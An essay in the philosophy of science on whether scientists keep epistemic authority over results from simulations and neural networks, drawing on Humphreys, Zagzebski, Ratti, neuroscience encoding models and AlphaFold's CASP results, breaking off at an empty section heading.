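# Whether humans retain epistemic authority over results that AI systems generate

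## What epistemic authority means and why computers put it in question

Epistemic authority is the standing to decide whether people should believe a result. In science it has usually belonged to people who could, with enough time and training, have got the result themselves or followed someone else's working. Computers have weakened the link between this authority and the ability to work through a result. For example, a meteorologist who studies thunderstorms may use a computer to divide the air over a county into several million small boxes and apply the equations of fluid flow to each box, second by second. The simulation shows that a storm of this kind splits in two after about forty minutes. She knows the equations and chose the size of the boxes, but she could not have calculated this by hand in a lifetime, and she cannot read back through the arithmetic to see where the split came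 from.

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys held that methods like hers push people away from the centre of knowledge-making, a view called the displacement claim. His critics reply that she remains in charge of the important steps, which are developing the method, evaluating its output and drawing conclusions from it. The dispute started with simulations of this sort and has since spread to AI systems that make predictions, prove theorems and run experiments.

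### Letting another judgement stand in for one's own

Philosophers often use "authority" for the party to whom a person defers. In 2012 Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher at the University of Oklahoma, developed an account of this modeled on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, explains that an authority in some domain is someone whom a conscientious person will let "stand in for" her when she tries to get at the truth there. Two of Zagzebski's conditions make this stronger than taking advice. Under preemption, the fact that the authority believes something replaces the person's own reasons on the question rather than being added to them. Under content-independence, she would have had the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed the opposite. If a hiker thinks the path lies to the left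 but her satellite navigation shows it to the right, she defers in Zagzebski's sense if she turns right and stops weighing her own evidence, such as the shape of the valley.

For this to be reasonable, she must herself conscientiously judge that she is more likely to end up with a belief that survives her later reflection if she trusts the device than if she works out the route herself. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) replied to reviewers who had asked what happens to a person's old reasons. She said that they go on supporting other beliefs and drop out only on the question where the person has accepted an authority. The hiker can still use the valley to infer where the stream must run.

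Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls this approach "Hobbesian" and argues that replacing all of one's earlier reasons leads to problematic results. On a rival view, the authority's opinion is one consideration among many. The disagreement matters for science because a researcher who has set aside all her own reasons on a question has no reasons left with which to catch the authority's mistakes. She keeps only her prior judgement about whether the authority deserves her deference.

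Zagzebski counts thermometers and navigation systems as authorities, so on her view a simulation or an AI system can be one too. Other philosophers define authority more narrowly. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that, on the conventional definition, an authority gives people information by testimony, and that most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. Bell proposes reasoning about such systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. The narrow definition would make humans the only authorities by wording alone, even if they deferred to a machine on every question.

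### Certifying a result, and merely having shaped it

Authority can also mean the standing to certify a result for a community. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) describes law and science as slow, costly institutions that modern societies task with settling the facts. When a court rules on which of two property deeds is valid, everyone else can rely on the ruling. Journal referees do similar work for scientific findings, as do the committees that approve drugs.

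A person can defer in Zagzebski's sense and still hold this second kind of standing. A chemist normally accepts her thermometer's reading in place of her own sense of warm and cold. But if it shows 40 degrees in a beaker of melting ice, she can discard the thermometer without knowing what went wrong in its circuits.

This suggests that a person has epistemic authority over a result if their judgement could overturn it on grounds they can assess. Both the power and the grounds are necessary. An official who may shelve a finding for any reason or none lacks the grounds, and a student who has spotted the error but whom nobody will hear lacks the power. The person doesn't have to retrace how the result was produced, since the ice was enough for the chemist. Someone who checks a result and accepts it has as much authority as someone who checks and rejects it.

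Influence over a result is weaker than epistemic authority over it. A person has influence over a result if her earlier choices shaped it, but that does not by itself enable her to judge it. For example, a programmer who writes a chess program decides how it values a bishop and how many moves ahead it searches. Once the program plays far better than she does, she cannot tell whether a strange move is brilliant or a mistake, even though her choices shaped every move it makes. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) draws on a similar point from the debate over autonomous weapons, that being "in the loop" does not by itself give a human control, because presence alone provides neither understanding nor the ability to change what the system does.

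Influence can become authority when one of the earlier choices was to build in a way to check the results. The chess programmer can play her program against a thousand opponents and count the wins, which gives her grounds to judge the program as a whole but not the single strange move. So one has to ask about authority separately for each result. Arguments that people remain in charge of computational science often rest on their influence over it, which does not by itself establish authority.

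### Humphreys's argument

Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, compared computational methods to scientific instruments, which extend the senses. A radio telescope detects properties that nobody can see, and astronomers often have good grounds to trust it, so scientific knowledge already reaches beyond the senses. Scientists can also apply a theory only where someone can solve its equations. Thagard, in a review also titled *Extending Ourselves*, writes that computation extends the mathematics scientists can use, as instruments extend what they can observe. Quantum chemistry depends on computation. The theory covers the energy levels of every molecule, but chemists can calculate those levels from first principles for only the smallest molecules. For the rest, they need layers of approximation and a great deal of computing.

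Some computations are so fast and complex that in practice no person or group can reproduce or understand them. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) argues that computational science therefore "uses methods that push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Philosophers from Locke to Kuhn had taken knowledge to be human knowledge. Humphreys argued that this no longer fits a growing number of fields, because "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities" now exist. This leads to what he called the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. The predicament arises only because people still have to do the evaluating, so on Humphreys's 2009 account they have been moved from the centre but not yet removed.

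The argument depends on Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. This is a weak condition. Printing and binding a book is opaque to most readers, but they could learn the process in a few weeks at a printworks. So in 2009 Humphreys added a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. Because the obstacle lies in X's nature, training cannot remove it, and every being of the same kind faces it.

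Opacity is relative to a person, so dividing up a calculation need not make it opaque to everyone. Schliesser, in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, recalls how Gaspard de Prony produced large mathematical tables during the French Revolution by giving many human computers a small piece of arithmetic each. The purpose of the whole could be quite obscure to them, but the mathematician at the top could still, in principle, check every step. Charles Babbage modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement.

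Electronic computers ended that arrangement. A computer that performs a billion steps a second can finish a trillion-step simulation in under seventeen minutes. A person who read one step a second without sleeping would need roughly 31,700 years to read every step. Ten thousand readers sharing the work could finish in a little over three years, but none of them would have read more than one ten-thousandth of the run. Humphreys accepted that large human collaborations also produce results that no single member fully understands, but he thought the opacity of computation had very different sources.

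The terms "impossible" and "epistemically relevant" in the definition are both open to argument. A being with our minds and a lifespan of 40,000 years could read the trillion steps, so they are impossible to read only because of how long people live and how fast they read, not because any step is too hard. As for relevance, Humphreys allowed that one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count. He also noted the long-standing question of whether an instrument's user must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. If not, much of what happens inside a simulation may not be epistemically relevant, and its opacity is less of a problem.

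Humphreys also distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which people do science that machines carry out at least in part, from an automated one, in which machines carry out all of it. Human abilities still constrain a hybrid science, because the output has to be put into a form that people can take in. Simulations and their displays therefore have to suit both the computer and its users. To show what happens otherwise, Humphreys quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Human abilities would not have to constrain an automated science. Humphreys found that scenario more interesting philosophically, but he expected the hybrid one to last for the near term and confined his 2009 argument to it.

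### Is any of this new?

The 2009 article was a reply to critics. *The Philosophy of Simulation* (Frigg and Reiss, 2009), published in the same issue of *Synthese*, argued that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". Frigg and Reiss accepted that simulation was new and valuable science and, like Humphreys, compared it to the microscope. But they thought that questions about whether to trust a simulation fall into two familiar groups. The first group concerns whether the computer's numbers come close to the true solution of the equations, which is a matter for mathematicians. The second concerns whether the equations represent the storm or the economy well enough, which is just as much an issue for a model that someone solves on paper.

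Their example was a double pendulum, a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. The equation of motion has an exact solution if the hinge is locked, but can only be solved numerically if the hinge is free. Freeing the hinge doesn't change what the symbols mean or how the model relates to the world. For example, the angle in the equation is still the angle of the hinge.

Humphreys replied that Frigg and Reiss had left out opacity altogether. They had argued that if a mathematician one day found an exact solution for the free-hinged pendulum, the model's relation to the world would not change. Humphreys answered that it would, because the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. They had also said that nothing would be lost if a future computer could calculate every state "in no time at all", which Humphreys called a philosophical fantasy. Prediction requires an answer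 before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for it. The philosophical question therefore depends partly on what people can do in practice, not only on what they could do in principle.

Frigg and Reiss conceded a point that matters more for authority than the dispute over novelty. When a model that someone has solved exactly fails to match the data, the fault must lie in its assumptions. When a simulation fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the calculation, or both, and the scientist does not know which. Even when a simulation matches the data, two errors may have cancelled out. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), Eric Winsberg, another philosopher of simulation, observed that modellers sometimes choose their equations partly to cancel errors in the calculation.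 In that case the two questions that Frigg and Reiss wanted to keep apart no longer have separate answers.

Frigg and Reiss seem largely right that the questions are old, though Humphreys seems right that people have lost one way of answering them. The meteorologist can no longer check the calculation by going through it, but she can rerun the simulation with smaller boxes and see whether the storm still splits. She can also try the program on a simple flow whose exact solution she knows, or compare the output with radar records of real storms. Because each of these checks could lead her to reject the result on grounds she understands, opacity alone does not take away her authority.

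How much authority a scientist keeps depends on how good the remaining checks are. These checks are weakest where simulation is most useful, since scientists often turn to simulation because observations are scarce. According to the *Encyclopedia*, practitioners and philosophers agree that simulations are opaque. They disagree about how much this matters. Computational reliabilists, for example, hold that a process shown to be reliable justifies belief in its results even if nobody can follow it.

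### Three stages of a piece of research

A scientist may be able to overturn a result at one stage of research but not at another, so it helps to separate development, evaluation and inference. Suppose an agronomist wants to know whether a new fertiliser raises wheat yields. In development, she chooses the question, data, method and standard. She picks the fields, decides to measure tonnes per hectare, and decides to count the fertiliser as effective if treated plots yield at least 5 per cent more than untreated ones. In evaluation, she decides whether the result meets that standard. It does, because the treated plots yield 8.4 tonnes per hectare and the untreated plots 7.9, a gain of about 6 per cent. In inference, she decides what the result entitles anyone to believe. She might conclude that the fertiliser works on clay in a wet year, but draw no conclusion yet about sandy soil.

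If a computer only weighs the grain and works out the percentage, very little changes, because she can reweigh a sack. If a program analyses the harvest and returns only the word "effective", her choices at the development stage still influence the answer but don't give her authority over it. At the evaluation stage, she can't judge the answer unless she can see the yields or plant another trial. At the inference stage, she may still have considerable authority, since she knows it rained all spring and can refuse to extend the finding to dry regions. A general verdict that humans are "still central" or "out of the loop" hides the fact that a person can have authority over a result at one stage and lack it at the next.

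### Neural networks

Many AI systems now used in science are neural networks, which are opaque in a further way. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. In a common kind of training, a training program compares the network's output with the right answer for many examples and changes the weights a little each time to reduce the error. People choose the layout of the layers and the training method, but training sets the weights, which in a large network number in the billions.

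The network's middle layers turn an image or a sentence into long lists of numbers, called its internal representations. In many image networks, a small grid of weights slides across the picture, and at each position the program multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. Later layers do further sums on those numbers. Ratti contrasts this with older practice in psychiatry, where a specialist helps to choose what the program should look at in a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex. A psychiatrist can explain why cortical thickness might matter, but a feature that emerges from training may predict just as well and correspond to nothing she has a word for. Ratti reports that Humphreys later described such representations as implicit, meaning that a person must work out what they refer to, and distributed, meaning that what they encode usually lies across many units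 at once.

A person can understand each step of the storm simulation, because it is an operation on a quantity such as pressure or wind speed, but there are a trillion steps, and reading them at one per second would take about 31,700 years. With a neural network, a reader could go through every multiplication and still not know what the intermediate numbers stood for. Thagard's summary of the 2004 book already separates these two sources of opacity: a process may run too fast for people to follow in detail, or there may be no explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs.

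The second kind directly affects evaluation. A network may reach high accuracy through a shortcut, such as sorting medical scans by a non-medical mark that happens to go with the diagnosis in its training data. Someone who could read the network's representations might see this at once, but without that ability an evaluator has to think of the possibility and then test for it. Failures are also harder to learn from. Air crash investigators use wreckage and flight recorders to find a cause, but Schliesser points out that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have no equivalent of the flight recorder. An investigator may establish that a model's output contributed to an accident and still not know what inside the model produced it.

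Humphreys thought machine learning was the clearest case in which people cannot translate a machine's way of representing the world into their own. Ratti finds this convincing for some systems but denies that scientists therefore lose control of the science they do with those systems.

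## Neural networks in neuroscience and cancer research: the argument that scientists stay central

The neuroscience of language is a good place to test Ratti's denial because researchers there have given neural networks a task that scientists used to do themselves, which is to describe what a person hears or sees in terms that predict the person's brain activity. In a typical experiment, a volunteer listens to a story in a scanner that records blood oxygen across the brain every second or two. A researcher turns each moment of the story into a list of numbers, called features, such as how long each word is and whether it is a noun. For each small patch of the brain, a statistical procedure called regression then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the features closest to the recorded activity. The researcher uses those weights to predict activity during a part of the story that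 she kept out of the fitting, and compares the prediction with the recording. Neuroscientists call this an encoding model.

*Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?* (Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) takes encoding models as its main example. It describes how scientists running an experiment with pictures used to choose features such as brightness, colour and content. Many now feed the same pictures to a neural network that engineers built for another purpose, such as labelling photographs, and use the numbers in its middle layers as the features. For stories, they use the internal states of a language model.

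Neuroscientists use neural networks mainly because the networks give better predictions of brain activity. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) analysed scans of 63 people listening to stories. The internal states of BERT, a widely studied language model, predicted brain activity better than parts of speech and grammatical relations did in nine of the ten brain regions they examined. One likely reason is that BERT's numbers for a word depend partly on the surrounding words. "Plan" is a noun in both "the secret plan" and "the old plan", but BERT's numbers for it differ between the two. In several regions BERT also did better than an older kind of network feature that gives each word the same numbers wherever it appears.

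In exchange, researchers lose the ability to interpret the result. If the regression gives word length a large positive weight in one brain area, a researcher can say that activity there rises with word length. But a single layer of a language model may hold thousands of numbers that mix grammar, meaning, context and other information. According to *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), a successful prediction from such a layer shows that the layer contains information relevant to the brain, but not which components carry it.

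Styger and colleagues report that neuroscientists disagree about how much this matters. Doerig and colleagues, who favour the networks, point out that labels people can understand are limited by researchers' imagination or by language, and that those limits need not apply to the brain. Guest and Martin, who are critics, compare the practice to predicting the time on an analogue clock from the digits on a digital one. Even a perfect prediction would not explain how either clock works.

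### What the scientists still choose

Styger and colleagues think the network has not replaced the scientist. People still choose the pictures or stories, set up the recordings, and select the network's architecture, its training data, and which of its internal outputs to use for prediction. They can also learn from these choices, for example by swapping one architecture for another and asking why the predictions improve.

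Styger and colleagues base their argument on what they call a practice perspective. They begin with the whole activity and ask who is doing it, for what purpose, with what freedom to choose, and who judges the results by what criteria. They take these questions from the philosopher Hasok Chang. Other philosophers often begin with an algorithm's output and ask whether anyone can justify it.

Styger and colleagues then use a scheme by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, who sorts technologies by what is on either side of them. A first-order technology stands between people and nature, as sunglasses do. A second-order technology stands between people and another technology, as a screwdriver does between a hand and a screw. A third-order technology has technology on both sides, as when household devices exchange signals with nobody present. An encoding model with network features looks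 third-order, because numbers from one program go into a second program that predicts scanner readings. Styger and colleagues redraw Floridi's diagram to include people and institutions, arguing that people designed and chose each program and will use the output.

Styger and colleagues conclude that machine learning displaces scientists to varying degrees, depending on which tasks they hand over and how much of each. Scientists have partly given up choosing features and have gained other work, such as finding out what a network's internal states represent and checking its output for social bias. But Styger and colleagues hold that the creation, testing and interpretation of the outputs "cannot be outsourced" to machine learning.

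Describing a scientific practice can show that people are involved, but people are involved in almost every process. An automated factory has designers, owners and customers, yet it may be that none of them knows why a batch is faulty. Styger and colleagues acknowledge that the mere presence of humans is not enough, and they ask scientists to reflect carefully on their design choices. However, a researcher can reflect carefully on a choice without finding out whether its result is true.

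Scientists also have less choice than the list suggests. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of adjustable weights, so most laboratories cannot train one, and many of the organisations that can will let outsiders use their models only through a restricted interface. Styger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who use such a model accept other people's design decisions. These researchers can choose the architecture and training data only by choosing a supplier. Styger and colleagues reply that researchers can still choose one whose principles they share, such as a group that publishes its models openly.

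### Choices that let a scientist reject the result

Some of the remaining choices affect the result without helping anyone to judge it. In tests with *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for building encoding models, reported accuracy changed substantially depending on how researchers matched the stream of words to the slower scanner, how long a delay they allowed for the brain's response, and how they split the data for testing. A laboratory could therefore raise a model's accuracy through a processing decision and mistake the gain for a discovery about the brain.

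Holding out part of the story differs from the researcher's other choices because it lets her test the model. If the model predicts the held-out minutes no better than chance, she can discard it without knowing what any of its weights mean, much as the chemist discarded her thermometer.

If the model passes, the scientist has grounds to believe that it predicts. Many people would also like to conclude that language models process language as the brain does. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) reanalysed three sets of brain recordings to see whether prediction scores could support that conclusion. Jia compared the language models' features with decoys, such as equally long lists of random numbers, or the model's own features moved to the wrong point in the recording. If the misplaced features predict just as well, the model's success cannot depend on what the speaker was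 saying at that moment. The model did better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it never beat both the baseline and the best decoy.

Jia's reanalysis counts only weakly against findings like those of Kumar and colleagues, because the models were doing badly even before Jia introduced the decoys. Their predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of the 414 comparisons. The test can also miss real similarities, since in one of the three data sets different people's brain activity failed to match by Jia's standard. The method is more persuasive than the conclusion, and it shows that a neuroscientist who cannot interpret a network can still think of a more mundane explanation for its success and build a decoy to test it.

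A scientist can also question an inference by thinking about language. Some researchers had found signs of a word in brain activity before the listener heard it, which seemed to support the theory that the brain constantly predicts what comes next. In *Language Models*, a commentary on this work, Antonello suggests that the signs may come from the statistical structure of language. For example, "salt and" usually comes before "pepper", so a recording of the brain's response to "salt and" would carry information about "pepper" even if the brain had predicted nothing.

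Researchers have also recovered some of the interpretability they gave up. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's dense internal states, which have 2,304 entries, as lists of about 32,000 entries with only a few active at once. People can often work out what an entry stands for by reading the sentences that activate it most strongly, and the team used labels such as "people", "scenery" and "emotions". Using scans of eight people who heard 200 sentences, they predicted brain activity about as well from these entries as from the original states, with an average of 18 entries per small patch of brain. The labels broadly agreed with what earlier researchers had concluded about the same patches from human annotations. Not every entry has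 a clear meaning, and two tracked little more than sentence length.

### Sorting tumours without explaining them

A researcher who has named a network's features still has to explain how they work together, and this is the problem in Ratti's example from cancer research. Ratti says that scientists have more epistemic control over a method the more fully it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that scientists be able to establish that what the method does meets the standards of their field. Tracing requires that at least one scientist be able to explain, in the field's own terms, how the method reached its result. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard laboratory technique for copying DNA, meets both conditions because biologists can check each step against shared benchmarks and explain how the steps produced the final reading. Control does not guarantee success,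 since a biologist may follow a method perfectly and find that it is a bad one.

Cancer biologists often want a mechanistic explanation, an account of the parts involved in a disease and how they interact. For example, a mutation may leave a receptor on a cell's surface permanently switched on, so that it keeps activating a protein inside the cell, and the cell keeps dividing. To get such an explanation from a neural network, a biologist would have to match the network's components to biological things, then translate the relations between the components into biological relations. Ratti, drawing on earlier work with Ezequiel López-Rubio, argues that this is impossible for the models that predict best. These models predict well because they use very many variables, but people can understand a mechanism only if it has few enough parts to hold in mind. Sparse autoencoders may make the matching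 easier, but they do not translate the relations.

Biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types, which does not require a mechanism. They can compare the network's groupings with clinical and laboratory measures and reject any that disagree with those measures or are unstable. The network then meets the tracking condition for classification but not for explanation. Ratti concludes that opacity impairs control only for "a narrow set of scientific goals".

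"Narrow" seems the wrong word for a set of impaired goals that includes mechanistic explanation, which Ratti says molecular biologists see as the goal of their discipline. But the narrower claim holds up. A biologist who rejects a tumour class because its patients have nothing medically in common is overturning a result on grounds she can assess.

### Deciding which mistakes matter

Ratti also argues that only part of a machine-learning system is opaque and that human judgement shapes the rest. He distinguishes two kinds of judgement. Value specification is deciding what a vague virtue means in practice. For example, a team that wants a representative data set must decide whether it should represent social groups, ethnic groups or types of equipment, and a team that wants a model to use few resources may measure running time or the number of arithmetic operations. Value choice is deciding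 which virtue to give up when two conflict. Medical records from an underserved area may make a data set more representative but leave many gaps in it.

One of his examples of value specification is the F-beta measure, a common score for classifiers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tumours are of an aggressive type. Model A flags 75 tumours as aggressive and is right about 60 of them. Model B flags 150 and is right about 90. Precision is the share of flagged tumours that really are aggressive, and recall is the share of aggressive tumours that the model flags. F-beta combines precision (P) and recall (R):

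F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Someone has to choose the number β. In effect, the score treats a missed aggressive tumour as β² times as bad as a false alarm, so a miss counts a quarter as much as a false alarm if β is 0.5 and four times as much if β is 2.

| | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | F when β = 0.5 | F when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
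| Model B | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Model A is better when β is 0.5 and model B is better when β is 2, with the switch at about 0.87. We cannot tell from the data which value is right, because that depends on what doctors will do with the answer. If a flag leads only to a second biopsy, a false alarm does little harm and a high β makes sense. If it leads straight to a harsh drug, a doctor may want a low β.

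A doctor who sets β therefore has some authority, not just influence. She understands the consequences of the two kinds of mistake, and can reject a model that makes too many of the worse kind. But she can score the models only because someone established by other means which 100 tumours were aggressive. Like the chess programmer, she can judge the model as a whole but not its classification of a particular tumour. Ratti claims only that such judgements give scientists "at least partial epistemic control", which seems right.

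### The pull towards prediction

Ratti thinks the tools also influence the scientists. He draws on the philosopher Hans Radder, who argued that a technology works as intended only if the people around it behave in certain ways, and therefore brings norms with it. Biologists who adopt opaque classifiers will do well only if they value classification. They still apply their own standards, but the tool limits which ones they can use. The doctor in the F-beta example could choose any β, but the score would not measure how well a model explains anything.

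If Ratti is right, fields that used to prize explanation should shift towards prediction as machine learning spreads. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) provide a way to check this in *From inference to prediction*. They searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning techniques and found about 4.9 million publications that mention at least one. They then labelled each technique by its usual purpose. Linear and logistic regression, which give a readable weight for each variable, went under "inference", meaning working out the mechanisms behind a phenomenon. Neural networks and other opaque methods went under "prediction".

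The share of these publications that use either kind of regression has fallen since 2016, most sharply in the health, life and social sciences. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that predictive techniques are displacing interpretable ones in fields that used to require interpretability.

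The trend fits Ratti's account, but "displacing" overstates it. If machine-learning papers in medicine double while papers that use logistic regression grow by half, regression's share falls by a quarter even though medical researchers use it more than before. Logistic regression is the most common technique in the collection over the whole period, at 11 per cent. When the team compared each field before and after 2015, both kinds of regression held steady or rose slightly in the social sciences, business and economics. The labels also overlap, since an encoding model is a linear regression on a neural network's internal states and so belongs under both. Keyword counts also can't show whether the tools pushed researchers towards prediction or researchers who already wanted prediction adopted the tools.

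The study's second trend bears more directly on authority. From 2015 to 2021, the growth came mostly from networks that researchers trained on their own data and could describe in a methods section. Since 2022, it has come from commercial language models, where researchers control only the prompt and the company decides what data to train on and when to update the model. Colleagues who doubt a result may be unable to find out what went into the model or to run the same version again. This weakens scientists' ability to evaluate results, which is where the authority Ratti describes is strongest.

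### Theory that nobody notices

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning without theory is impossible, where theory means any prior idea of what the subject is like. People bring such ideas in when they formulate the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Some scientists and philosophers instead describe machine learning as a way to learn from data without theory, which would leave people with little to contribute except the data.

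Part of the case comes from a set of mathematical results called the no free lunch theorems. Suppose a program has learned from a thousand labelled tumours and must now label two new ones as aggressive or mild. If all four possible combinations of true labels are equally likely whatever the program has learned, any pair of guesses will get one right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. The program can do better only if the new tumours resemble the old ones in some way that its design can use. The data alone cannot guarantee this, so someone has to assume it.

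Andrews's main example of what happens when people forget this comes from the study of gene activity in single cells. Biologists measure thousands of genes in each cell, use a sequence of programs to reduce the measurements to a two-dimensional plot, and often read the clusters in the plot as groups of similar cells. Supporters recommend the method because it seems to need little human input. In 2021 the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a simple shape whose structure they already knew. They could not recognise the shape in the resulting plot, which also showed groups that were not in the original data. Andrews contrasts this method with the protein-structure system AlphaFold, whose designers deliberately built biological knowledge into it.

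Andrews is right that people always contribute something. But the biologists who read the plots had contributed a lot by choosing the programs and settings, and this left them less able to judge the result, because they mistook the effects of their choices for facts about cells. Chari and Pachter could overturn that interpretation because they had arranged to know the answer in advance.

### Whether testing and interpretation can be handed over

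The claim that people cannot outsource creating, testing and interpreting outputs could be a finding, a norm or a definition. Styger and colleagues say their argument is partly descriptive and partly normative, but do not say which part this claim belongs to.

As a finding, this goes beyond their evidence, which shows that neuroscientists did these things in the cases they describe, not that nobody could hand them over. Neuroscientists already delegate some of this work. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about what people were hearing, and used the answers as features. According to a reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026), 35 questions were enough to predict brain activity about as well as a language model's internal states. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026),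 in *SCRIBE*, took 65 properties that earlier researchers had drawn from neuroscience and psychology, such as colour, movement and pleasantness, and had four language models rate how strongly each applied to a word in its context. "Knife" could therefore score differently in a sentence about chopping vegetables and one about an injury. AI systems such as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers now also choose methods themselves.

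The claim is easier to defend as a norm. Styger and colleagues end by saying that displacement is "largely a choice", which would make little sense if scientists could not hand these tasks over, so they are better read as saying that scientists should not. Kolling and colleagues show one way to delegate without giving up judgement. They asked 921 people to rate some of the same words and properties as the models, and found that the models' ratings reached 75 to 81 per cent of the highest correlation that the noise in human ratings would allow. The models also scored lower than people on average, by about 0.7 to 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 6, a bias that anyone who uses the ratings can now take into account.

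Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, comes closest to the definitional reading. Engelhardt, a physicist, lists five things that students who direct AI systems must still do themselves: pose the problem, choose the physical model and own its assumptions, predict the result before running anything, specify the checks, and take final responsibility. Engelhardt calls posing the problem, owning the model and taking responsibility "constitutive of doing science", so they remain human tasks however good AI becomes.

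This argument does more to define science than to show that scientists will stay central. If science by definition requires a person to take responsibility, then an AI system that poses and answers its own questions is not doing science, but drug companies and governments might still rely on its answers. Similarly, a car can't win a marathon, because a marathon must be run on foot, but someone who only needs a message taken to Athens will send a car. Other people can also assign responsibility, as when an editor holds an author responsible for a false claim that the author had no way of spotting.

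Engelhardt's argument about checks has more force. If a student lets an AI system decide what would count as evidence that its own simulation is correct, the reasoning is circular. Asking the same model twice helps little, because both answers share its biases. This rules out letting a system certify itself, although a quite different system might be able to do the checking. Engelhardt also proposes a principle of validation authority: delegation is safe exactly when the person delegating can still validate the output. A physicist can test a simulation by checking whether it conserves energy, or by running it on a case with a known solution. Scientists therefore need to keep the ability to validate results, but the principle does not guarantee that they will.

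In both fields, scientists could still overturn a result when they evaluate it, by checking it against held-out brain recordings or against clinical and laboratory measures. They could also refuse to treat an accurate prediction as an explanation when they draw inferences from it. Scientists influence the result while developing the model too, but this gives them grounds to reject it only if they build in a check against such data.

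## AlphaFold: relying on predictions no one can trace

AlphaFold, a neural-network system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, mostly proteins whose shapes nobody has measured. Biologists who use it therefore often have nothing to check a result against, unlike the cancer biologist with her clinical measures.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, and what the protein does in a cell depends on that structure. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring a structure is slow and costly, and for some proteins it does not work at all. By 2020 the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held about 170,000 structures.

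AlphaFold starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one position often works only with a matching change at the other. The network combines these patterns with what it has learned from known structures to predict the coordinates of the protein's atoms.

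DeepMind's engineers built some biology into the network, but nobody can say what rule it uses to get from sequence to shape. There is also no theory to compare that rule with, since biologists know of no general principle that explains how proteins fold, as Zakharova (2025) points out in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. AlphaFold therefore fails Ratti's tracing condition, and the case for believing its predictions has to rest on tests.

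### The blind contest

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have measured, or are about to measure, but have not yet published. Teams send in predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the measured ones. This is a strict held-out test because the developers neither choose the proteins nor see the measured structures before predicting them.

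To compute CASP's main score, the global distance test, a program lays the predicted chain over the measured one, finds the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their measured positions, and averages the four percentages. An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 angstroms apart. If 80 per cent of the amino acids are within 1 angstrom, 92 per cent within 2, 98 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 92.5.

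AlphaFold2's median score in the 2020 CASP contest was 92.4. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog otherwise critical of DeepMind's claims, CASP's researchers regarded a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy, and AlphaFold2 was the first system to reach it. DeepMind reported a median error of 0.96 angstroms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. By 2024 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and its researchers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper had won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

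The global distance test uses only one central atom from each amino acid. It leaves out the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Side chains often carry out a protein's chemical reactions, and a drug usually has to fit against them. Because the score is an average over the whole protein, it can also be high when one stretch is badly wrong. So a score above 90 is strong evidence about the overall fold but much weaker evidence about the details.

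### Comparing predictions with experimental maps

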